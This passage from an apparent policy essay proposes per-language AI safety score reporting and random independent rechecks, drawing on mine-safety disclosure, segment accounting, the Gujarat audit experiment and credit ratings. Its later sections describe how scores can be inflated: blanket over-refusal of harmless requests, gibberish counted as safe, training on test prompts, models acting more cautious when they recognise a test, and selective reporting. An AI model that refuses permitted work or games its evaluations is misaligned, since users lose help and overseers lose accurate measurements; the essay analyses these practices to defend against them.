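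Managers may also have responded to top executives having to sign off on the safety records. The chief executive and finance chief of a US public company must personally certify its annual report, which now included records that had previously gone to a mine manager and a government website. The market reactions support the investor explanation but don't rule this one out.

If either explanation is right, where developers publish their scores could matter as much as publishing them at all. Anthropic's April 2026 table appeared in a long technical document. A law could require a publicly traded developer to repeat the same table in its annual report, at almost no cost.

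But the mine owners were already subject to inspections and fines, and inspectors could order miners out of a dangerous area. Disclosure had some effect beyond that of this enforcement, but the study can't show that it would have worked alone. A reporting rule for AI might have to work without similar enforcement. Mine owners also had well-known ways to reduce injuries, such as better roof supports and ventilation, while developers may not know how to make a model much safer in Hausa.

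### How companies combined their business lines

A large company's total profit can hide a failing division, so US accounting rules have required companies to report separately on their "segments", or lines of business, since the 1970s. The original standard, SFAS 14, required companies to divide their results by industry, but they could define an industry so broadly that it covered everything they did. Analysts lobbied for more detail, and in 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, replaced the standard with SFAS 131. Companies then had to report on the same divisions that their managers used internally to judge performance, and IBM went from reporting one segment to reporting seven.

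Companies also had to restate their last year under the old standard using the new one. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) therefore compares two reports on the same company for the same year. Of 2,999 companies, 664 (22%) reported more than one segment under the old standard, and 1,207 (40%) did under the new one. About a quarter of the companies that had reported a single segment now reported more than one. Fewer than 2% of all the companies reported fewer segments than before.

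The new detail helped even analysts, who had already known some of it. Their earnings forecasts became more accurate for companies whose number of segments had changed. Share prices had not fully reflected the information either, and Berger and Hann found some evidence that investors had been less aware of the bad news than of the good. Investors tend to value a conglomerate at less than its parts would be worth separately, but they had applied only a small discount to companies that had concealed their different businesses. Once the new reports came out, that discount grew to slightly more than the average for companies that had disclosed their different businesses all along.

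Some companies also changed their behavior. Conglomerates are often criticized for using money from strong divisions to support weak ones. The more the new standard increased a company's reported transfers between segments, the more the company cut its real transfers in the year before its first report under that standard. Like the chemical companies that reduced pollution before the public had reacted, these managers seem to have acted before most outsiders could see the figures.

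According to *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting*, the evidence on why companies had combined segments is mixed. Some companies seem to have been hiding poor results. But Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, studied companies that had previously reported only one segment and concluded that they had been hiding profitable businesses in industries with little competition so that rivals would not notice them.

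A developer can hide poor results in one language in the same way. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 24% of harmful requests in Hausa, 4% in Swahili and 2% in Afrikaans. The developer could report an average of 10% for "African languages", and readers couldn't work out the Hausa rate. Average safety scores are also easier to manipulate than company totals. A company can make one division look better by moving its costs elsewhere, but it still has to reconcile the segments with its total accounts. A developer can lower the average itself by testing less in Hausa. If only a tenth of the prompts were in Hausa and the rest were divided equally between the other two languages, the developer would report about 5% for the same model.

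Developers may prefer to publish only an average, even if buyers assume the worst about those that do not break it up. Economists use the term "unravelling" for the argument that such suspicion leads companies to disclose voluntarily. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm*, a theoretical paper, shows why this argument can fail. A company may feel obliged to reveal its total but still keep the segments secret, because good news about one segment reveals bad news about another. If a developer reports an average of 5% across five equally weighted languages and then advertises its better result of 1% in English, readers can calculate that the other four average 6%.

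A law could copy SFAS 131 and require developers to publish safety results with the same breakdown they use internally. Such a law would have covered the seven languages whose results Anthropic pooled in September 2026, and it would require no new tests. But a company has to know how its divisions are doing to run them, while a developer can sell a model for years without knowing its unsafe response rate in Hausa. A rule based only on internal reports would give the developer a reason not to measure that rate. A list of languages that every developer must report on would remove that reason.

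Companies generally have to report a segment separately only if it makes up at least 10% of their revenue, profit or assets. This is sensible for investors, who lose little if a tiny division fails. A similar threshold for safety results would leave out most languages, since few would reach 10% of a developer's business, and an attacker can use a language that brings in no revenue.

SFAS 131 also made companies harder to compare. It let each company use its own measure of segment profit, even one that didn't follow normal accounting rules, so two competitors' figures for similar divisions could mean different things. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 1999 that some companies put off complying and hoped to find "creative ways around certain requirements". A per-language rule that let each developer use its internal tests would also make results hard to compare.

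### Share prices, standards and liability

Some AI developers are now publicly traded, so safety news could affect their share prices. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, passing the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which also develops AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mining shares reacted to danger orders, so AI shares might react to a very bad safety result. They are much less likely to react to a bad result in Hausa, unless it threatened to cost the company money through a lawsuit, a lost contract or a scandal.

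In the prospectus it filed before listing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its section on risks has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm to everyone else.

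Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to issue a periodic statement on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says the company's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results. Safety scores for each language would be results, and this statement would be a natural place for them.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate and argues that this one plays down the danger from AI. A developer can warn at length that its models may be less safe in some languages without giving the rate of unsafe responses in any of them. To prevent this, a reporting rule would have to require numbers in a fixed table.

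Those numbers would need agreed definitions. Accounting has detailed standards for when a company may count a sale as revenue, although accountants still argue about difficult cases. AI developers have no comparable standards for which prompts to use, how to count an unclear answer, or whether to test the model with its standing instructions, which made a large difference to Fable 5.1's results.

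Liability also depends on definitions. Under the Securities Act, investors who lose money can sue over an important false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This works for revenue because a court can check the figure against the accounting rules. Suppose a developer reports a 5% unsafe response rate in Telugu, and native speakers later put the rate at 10%. It would be hard to call the 5% false if the developer honestly used a lenient automated grader and no rule forbade doing so.

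US law already prohibits some false safety claims. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that leaves out most of the everyday harms that a Hindi score would cover. A listed developer that falsified its language scores in a prospectus or annual report would also risk a lawsuit from investors. However, the investors would have to show that the false score mattered to someone buying shares, which would be difficult for a language with few paying customers. A reporting rule would therefore need its own penalty for false figures, one that doesn't depend on harm to investors.

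The threat of lawsuits can lead companies to disclose more bad news or to say less. According to the NBER summary, so many changes in annual reports may be negative because shareholders have successfully sued over concealed bad news. But Chakravorti notes that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If publication is voluntary, a developer with that worry has a reason to publish less. A legal duty to publish would remove the option of staying silent, but a developer could still distort the figures if it expected nobody to check them. Companies must have an outside auditor check their financial accounts, though they choose and pay the auditor.

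## The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat, and who could check AI safety scores

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also used to choose and pay their own auditors. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring the more polluting plants to file an annual environmental audit. A private audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

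As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could bar firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

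### Four changes at once

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. By random assignment, 233 plants came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

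1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

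Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, adjusted for region.

| | According to auditors | According to repeat measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
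| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors often reported figures just below the limit. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit for particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases), but only 19% were in that range in the repeat measurements. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, when the true share was 59%.

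Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't have come from more honest firms signing up for the experiment.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that increase could be due to chance.

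Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

A reporting rule with no minimum score could punish a developer for reporting a rate of 5% in Telugu when the true rate was 15%, but it would not punish the 15% rate itself. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that independent checks make reported figures more accurate. It is weaker evidence that accurate figures alone would make models safer, because the plants that cut their pollution faced possible penalties.

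### Why nobody knows which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. A plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeat measurements would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. And a randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still have reason to skip the work.

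The experiment gives hints about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump at the other plants. But pay for accuracy began for all the auditors at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the scheme would be guessing that it works on its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

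### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest on a much larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to grade them. A bank that disliked one agency's likely grade could go to another. The agencies gave their top grade to many securities that later collapsed.

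Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment is part of the problem. One found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the staff who rated new ones for paying clients. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

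A few famous agencies dominated the credit rating market, and each had a valuable reputation to protect, but that didn't keep them honest. This is a reason to doubt that reputation alone would keep a handful of prestigious AI auditors honest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front, but the companies that issued securities still chose who rated them.

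### Who could check a score in Hindi or Hausa

Government AI institutes don't depend on developers' fees, though a government might be lenient with a domestic company it wants to succeed. They can also find speakers of the languages being tested. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had its members' experts translate or check test questions in ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum considers such institutes natural partners for native-language testing because they are publicly funded and rooted in their own countries. Any institute can test a public model as an ordinary customer, but getting access before release is harder. In the United States, the president asked developers in a 2026 order to give the government early access voluntarily, according to Quartz.

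The institutes' main weakness is limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, a developer could release its model if the institute missed a deadline, so the requirement would depend on the institute having enough staff to finish on time. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that a team of 36 people enforces the AI Act in Europe. Neither body could easily check dozens of languages for every new model.

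A shared industry test would spread the work. The best known is AILuminate, from the non-profit consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risks of AI products. The test sends prompts to a model and uses a group of other models to grade the answers, so it needs no access to the model's inner workings. Experts from Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create it, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. This is less of a conflict of interest than developers paying for their own grades, but it still gives them a say in the test they take.

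AILuminate has been slow to add languages. It launched in English, with French, Chinese and Hindi due in early 2025. French arrived by February 2025, with Chinese and Hindi then promised for later that year (Business Wire). In May, MLCommons (2025) announced a partnership with an Indian trade association to develop the Hindi test. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed English, French and Chinese as covered, and Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese as planned. MLCommons' *AILuminate Multimodal* calls the Chinese test "limited". For the planned languages, MLCommons is preparing more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, written for local relevance and validated by native speakers. None of the covered or planned languages is African.

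The results come as grades, which buyers may find easier to use than percentages, but grades are too coarse to confirm a developer's figure of 5%. Grades also depend on the type of test. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

Universities and speaker communities have the best language skills. The Frontier Model Forum describes a challenge organised by a Singapore agency in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. Researchers can use public models as customers, though developers can close their accounts. They are mostly independent, but some rely on developers for funding or free use of models. Their projects also tend to end when the grant does. The researchers in Gujarat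 hired engineering colleges for a defined, repeated task. A regulator could make a similar but permanent arrangement with universities that have strong departments in, say, Hausa or Telugu.

Commercial auditors could hire speakers of each language and work all year, and a contract or law could give them access to internal records, but there are few such auditors so far. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts from the view that no healthy market for independent AI verification exists. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that private assessors would have to start from scratch. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to assess.

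Having so few customers also threatens auditors' independence. An auditor that worked only for five equally large developers would lose 20% of its revenue if one left. Even an auditor with other clients might hesitate to offend one of these developers.

### Laws and proposals for independent testing

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law signed in July 2026 that will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the law, whose main duties concern catastrophic risks such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Levi and colleagues mention no duty to test models or report results for each language.

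California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 doesn't mention languages, but it wouldn't stop a verifier from specialising in them. The software trade group BSA still considers a separate state framework for verifiers premature.

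The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require developers to publish "each language supported" by a new model, but a list of languages would satisfy this requirement. The bill would require yearly compliance audits, and the very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would send its reports to a federal official and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

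Developers have asked for independent testing too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each leading developer engage at least one independent evaluator for four kinds of catastrophic risk. In September, OpenAI called for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's summary and The Next Web's account of OpenAI's proposal contain nothing about languages.

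The *FRONTIER Act* and SB 813 both let a developer pay its auditor but forbid fees that depend on the result. This leaves most of the Gujarat problem in place, because an auditor who earns the same fee whatever the report says can still expect to lose next year's contract over a harsh one.

ARI's plan comes closest to the Gujarat rules. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. At first the government would do all the examining. If a good market developed, each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned, and any marked difference between their findings would lead to a review. The plan covers five types of severe risk and doesn't mention languages, but a regulator could use the same structure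 to check a safety score in Hindi.

### A random recheck of languages

Suppose a reporting rule lists 40 languages. Twice a year, each developer files a figure for every language, along with its prompts, the model's answers and the grades, and keeps that version of the model available. After developers file, the regulator draws eight languages by lottery to recheck, the same 20% as in Gujarat. If developers knew the eight in advance, they could take care over those and neglect the rest. All 40 go back into the next draw, so developers can't safely neglect a language that has just been rechecked.

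Languages marked "not tested" should also stay in the draw. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants filed no audit, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones. A developer gains less by skipping a language if the regulator might test it anyway and publish the result.

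The regulator then assigns a team of fluent speakers to each language and pays it from a fund that all the developers contribute to. Illinois already lets its agency divide the cost of running its law among large developers. Universities could supply many of the teams, and commercial auditors could check the developers' testing logs for results they had left out.

Each team does two jobs. It regrades a sample of the developer's stored answers without seeing the original grades, to find out whether the developer's automated judge was too lenient. It also sends the model 300 secret prompts from ordinary customer accounts, to find out whether the score holds up on questions the developer has never seen. The accounts need to look ordinary because a developer that recognised the test could make the model more cautious for the occasion. (Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits, but not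 of the repeat measurements.)

A gap between the two figures doesn't prove dishonesty, since the secret prompts may be harder. The regulator can check this by testing every developer's model in the same eight languages with the same prompts. If every model does about four points worse in Telugu than its developer reported, the prompts are a likely cause. If one model does ten points worse and the rest match their reports, its developer should explain the difference.

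The chance of catching a false figure depends on the draw and on the size of the sample. Suppose a developer reports an unsafe response rate of 5% in Telugu, the true rate is 15%, and the regulator investigates if at least 30 of the 300 answers are unsafe. Assuming accurate graders and prompts of similar difficulty:

- The chance that the lottery picks Telugu is 8/40, or 20%.
- If it does, the recheck will find at least 30 unsafe answers about 99% of the time.
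- The chance of catching the false figure in one filing is therefore about 20%. If the developer repeats it in four filings over two years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

An honest developer with a true rate of 5% would reach 30 unsafe answers in fewer than one in a thousand rechecks. A smaller deception is harder to catch. If the true rate were 10%, the recheck would reach 30 only about half the time, so the chance of catching the deception would be about 10% per filing.

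Falsifying several languages is riskier. With *k* false figures, the chance that the lottery picks at least one of them is

1 − C(40 − *k*, 8) / C(40, 8)

where C(*n*, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight languages from *n*. This gives 50% for three false figures and 69% for five.

Any one draw would miss most false figures, so the penalty has to be large. Illinois allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. If a developer had a 20% chance of being caught, the maximum fine would cost it $200,000 on average, which is very little for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. A fine tied to revenue would deter more, and publishing the discrepancy might hurt the developer more than either fine if corporate buyers read it. The regulator should also treat honest mistakes differently. A developer that reported a wide margin of error, or said its judge was unreliable in Telugu,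 should not pay the same penalty as one that dropped the bad answers.

In this scheme, the developer reports the figure, as the auditor did in Gujarat, and the speakers check it, as the engineering colleges did. But judging an answer in Telugu leaves more room for error than measuring soot, so the speakers' grades need checking as well. A separate team could regrade a fifth of the answers, and the regulator could pay graders a bonus when the two grades agree. Graders might then guess what their colleagues would say, so the regulator should also mix in some answers whose grades a panel has already discussed and settled.

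### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of speakers

Developers would probably object first to the cost. Grading one developer's answers to the secret prompts would take 400 hours if two people each graded 300 answers in each of eight languages, at five minutes an answer. For five developers that is 2,000 hours, or $100,000 at $50 an hour, and regrading the stored answers might double that. Writing the prompts could cost more than grading the answers, because the regulator needs a set ready in all 40 languages before each draw. At 20 minutes a prompt, 12,000 prompts would take 4,000 hours and cost $200,000. These are rough guesses that leave out management and security, but even several times the total would be small for these companies. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. No similar estimate exists for safety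 scores, so the claim that the cost is low is easier to defend than any claim about the size of the benefit.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Prompts about weapons can be dangerous, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that translators, translation services and grading platforms create more ways for them to leak. Export controls may also restrict who can see them. The recheck could leave those prompts to government institutes with secure facilities and cover everyday harms such as fraud, self-harm and violence. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle, because testers would need to see only the model's answers and the developer's test files. But a developer should be able to contest a penalty, and would need to see the prompts to do so, so the regulator could show them to the developer on appeal and then retire them.

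The shortage of expert speakers is the hardest problem to solve with money. For tests on weapons, the Forum says, graders need both native fluency and expertise in the subject, and few people have both. Tests for everyday harms need less expertise. For example, a fluent speaker with some training can usually tell whether an answer helps someone commit fraud. One team can also grade every developer's answers. Drawing languages at random reduces how many the regulator tests at once, but the regulator still needs graders on call in all 40, and in a small language the few qualified graders may already work for the developers. Where the regulator can't assemble an independent team, it should mark the developer's figure "not verified".

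## Raising a language's safety score without making the model safer

A random recheck can catch a developer that reports a false figure, but it is less useful when a correct figure misleads. For instance, if a model refused every request in Hindi, fluent graders would confirm that it gave no unsafe answers. Its developer would have met the measure without necessarily fixing the problem, like the food companies that stopped just below a labelling limit.

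Nobody has shown that a developer has deliberately done this in one language. But there is good evidence that such methods can raise scores, and AI companies have had one well-documented dispute over selective reporting.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is often a reaction to a single word. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Researchers measure the problem with lists of requests that sound dangerous but are not. Two such tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, showed that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones (*PowerBench*, 2026). Making a model refuse more requests in Hindi is easier than teaching it to tell harmful Hindi requests from harmless ones.

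A filter that blocks prompts before they reach the model can also raise a language's safety score without making the model safer. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) sent 2,680 harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese to each of 14 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because their developers' filters blocked every prompt. The test includes no harmless prompts, so a filter that also blocked half of all harmless questions would get the same score as a precise one.

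Estimates of over-refusal vary widely depending on the questions asked. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and six African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found an average over-refusal rate of 9.8% in low-resource languages. When *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu and 0.44% overall, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. Over-refusal is probably a minor nuisance for most people but a larger one for some, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

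### Scoring harmful and harmless requests together

The obvious countermeasure is to make developers publish both rates, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Suppose model A refuses 92% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 99% and 45%. B wins on harmful requests alone. A simple combined score subtracts one rate from the other:

score = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

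Model A scores 0.92 − 0.04 = 0.88 and model B scores 0.99 − 0.45 = 0.54, so A ranks higher. A model that refused everything or nothing would score zero.

But a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones also scores 0.54. It lets through 40% of harmful requests, compared with B's 1%, so no regulator should treat the two as equally safe. The subtraction gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, however serious the harm and however common each kind of request. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dangerous-sounding requests are harmful. Model A would let through 4 of them and refuse 38 harmless requests, while Model B would let through one at most and refuse about 430 harmless requests. B's extra refusals might be worth the inconvenience for questions about nerve gas, but probably not for questions about medicines. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers decide how to weigh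 them.

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, also gives both measures. According to the report, Cohere tested safety in nine languages and worked with native speakers on the harmless prompts too. In five of the languages, no competitor tested beat Command A on one measure without doing worse on the other.

Publishing a figure for harmless prompts alongside the one for harmful prompts roughly doubles the testing. The harmless prompts need to be chosen just as carefully, because a developer could otherwise pick bland questions that no model would refuse. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a model whose refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal tests.

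### Nonsense that counts as safe

Publishing both rates still doesn't reveal that a model can barely write in a language. If a model replies to every Yoruba prompt with gibberish, its unsafe response rate is zero, and so is its over-refusal rate, because it never refuses.

*XL-SafetyBench* measures this problem directly, using 450 disguised harmful prompts for each of ten countries, written in a main language of the country. Native speakers chose the underlying requests. Some of the Korean ones involve fraud with *jeonse*, a large lump-sum deposit that tenants pay. The researchers tested ten leading international models on every country's prompts and 27 local models on the prompts for the country each was built for. An automated judge sorted the replies into successful attacks, proper refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies.

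The leading models almost never gave irrelevant replies. Among the local models, the share of successful attacks and the share of irrelevant replies had a correlation of −0.81, so the models that seemed to resist attacks best tended to give irrelevant replies most often. This is partly arithmetic, because the three shares add up to 100%. A model that falls for 90% of attacks can give irrelevant replies to at most 10%.

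Two other results are harder to explain that way. Seven local models each failed on fewer than 35% of attacks, but four of those gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. The researchers also gave the models everyday tasks, such as planning an event, with a local taboo hidden in the details. Models that gave more irrelevant replies to attacks also tended to engage less with these tasks (correlation −0.71).

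In French, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against CroissantLLM, a French local model, compared with 52.9% against GPT-5.4. A buyer who saw only these attack results would choose CroissantLLM without knowing that it scored close to chance on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found the same effect in four small models. Their average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. With copyright questions excluded, the rate fell only on requests the models did not understand. On requests they understood, it was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. In larger models, most of the harmless answers were actual refusals.

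Publishing the share of unintelligible or off-topic replies would expose this, provided the figure covered harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Fluent speakers would have to check how the replies were labelled, which adds to the cost.

### Thinner answers

Safety training can also make a model's answers to harmless requests worse, even when the model complies. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured this loss in four open-weight models by comparing each with a copy whose weights had been edited to remove most of its tendency to refuse. Both versions answered 300 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in each of six languages, and an automated judge picked the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons that the edited copy won.

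For most models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. In many cases it also reduced harmful answers less in those languages. Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty. On the hardest of the three sets of prompts, the loss in helpfulness came mainly from refusals. On the other two, safety training barely changed the refusal rate, so an over-refusal rate would not show the loss. The judge preferred the edited copy on those sets mostly because its answers were more practical or covered more.

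The Qwen3 models are an exception to the paper's claim that non-English users consistently lose more. For Qwen3-32B, the safety cost was 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in Arabic. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that did not carry over to other languages, so users in those languages got fuller answers and less protection. They then trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with English safety examples and one without, and again found the highest safety cost in English. Which users lose more therefore depends on the model. The study also used machine-translated prompts and covered only five languages besides English.

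Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a closed model, because they can't edit its weights, but they could grade how helpful its answers are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, checks whether an answer is safe and, if so, rates its helpfulness on a four-point scale. This gives a model credit for explaining how fireworks work while leaving out the quantities, a kind of answer that a count of refusals handles badly. But helpfulness is more subjective than refusal, so graders would disagree more often.

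### Training on the test

If the test prompts are public, a developer can train its model to refuse those prompts while it still answers the same requests when they are reworded. This can also happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where many tests are posted. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) checked seven popular models against seven multilingual tests and, in nearly every combination, found signs that the model had been trained on the test.

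Training on test questions is harder to detect when the questions have been translated. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), researchers trained models on translated test questions, and the models' scores on the English originals went up. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) warns that checks limited to English can miss such training. If safety tests work the same way, a developer could raise a model's scores in both Hindi and English by training it on a Hindi translation of a test, and a search of the training data for the English prompts could miss it.

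The size of the effect on safety scores is uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters that flag harmful text on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. The filter with the highest overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts. However, the intent behind the new prompts was better hidden, so they were harder as well as unfamiliar. The same problem affects *AIR-BENCH Live*, which replaced an older test's prompts. English scores fell by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.69 to 0.49. A better experiment would compare published prompts with unpublished ones of the same difficulty.

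Secret prompts that the regulator replaces regularly are the best defence, but secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to check, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines in private evaluations of AI models. A bad translation in a secret Telugu prompt, for example, could go unnoticed for years. Testing a closed model also means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so the regulator would have to replace them after each round. Writing new prompts was already the largest expense in the recheck of 40 languages.

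### Choosing the test and the judge

A developer that never sees the questions in advance can still choose which test to report. On the translated prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, Grok models did worse in English than in Bengali. On *XL-SafetyBench*, 3.1% of the American attacks succeeded against Grok 4.20, compared with between 21% and 48% of the attacks for each of the other nine countries. The two tests use prompts that differ in content and difficulty, so both results can be correct, and a company could truthfully publish whichever suited it.

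The choice of judge can matter even more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety tests based on AI companies' usage policies and used every test's judge and grading instructions to score 13 open models' answers to each test's prompts. On one set of prompts, the test's own judge rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another judge rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first judge counted almost any answer as unsafe, and the second counted only those with specific harmful details. Changing the judge typically moved a model's score more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers call this suggestive because they tested so few models.

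The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever combination the researchers used. Models in the middle changed rank more, and one built for finance moved nine places. A developer could easily overtake a close competitor by choosing a different judge, but could hardly hide a terrible score that way.

A fixed protocol for all developers would prevent this, but one judge may not suit every language. For *Command A*, Cohere had the judge read English translations of the answers in some languages and the original answers in others, depending on which had worked better in trials. Under a fixed protocol, developers couldn't make that sensible adjustment unless the regulator made it for everyone. They could also exploit the official judge's biases. Research that Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite found that starting an answer with an apology can heavily sway some judges.

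### The best of several runs

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, is the best-documented case of alleged selective reporting in AI. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased versions there and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 in early 2025 before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March.

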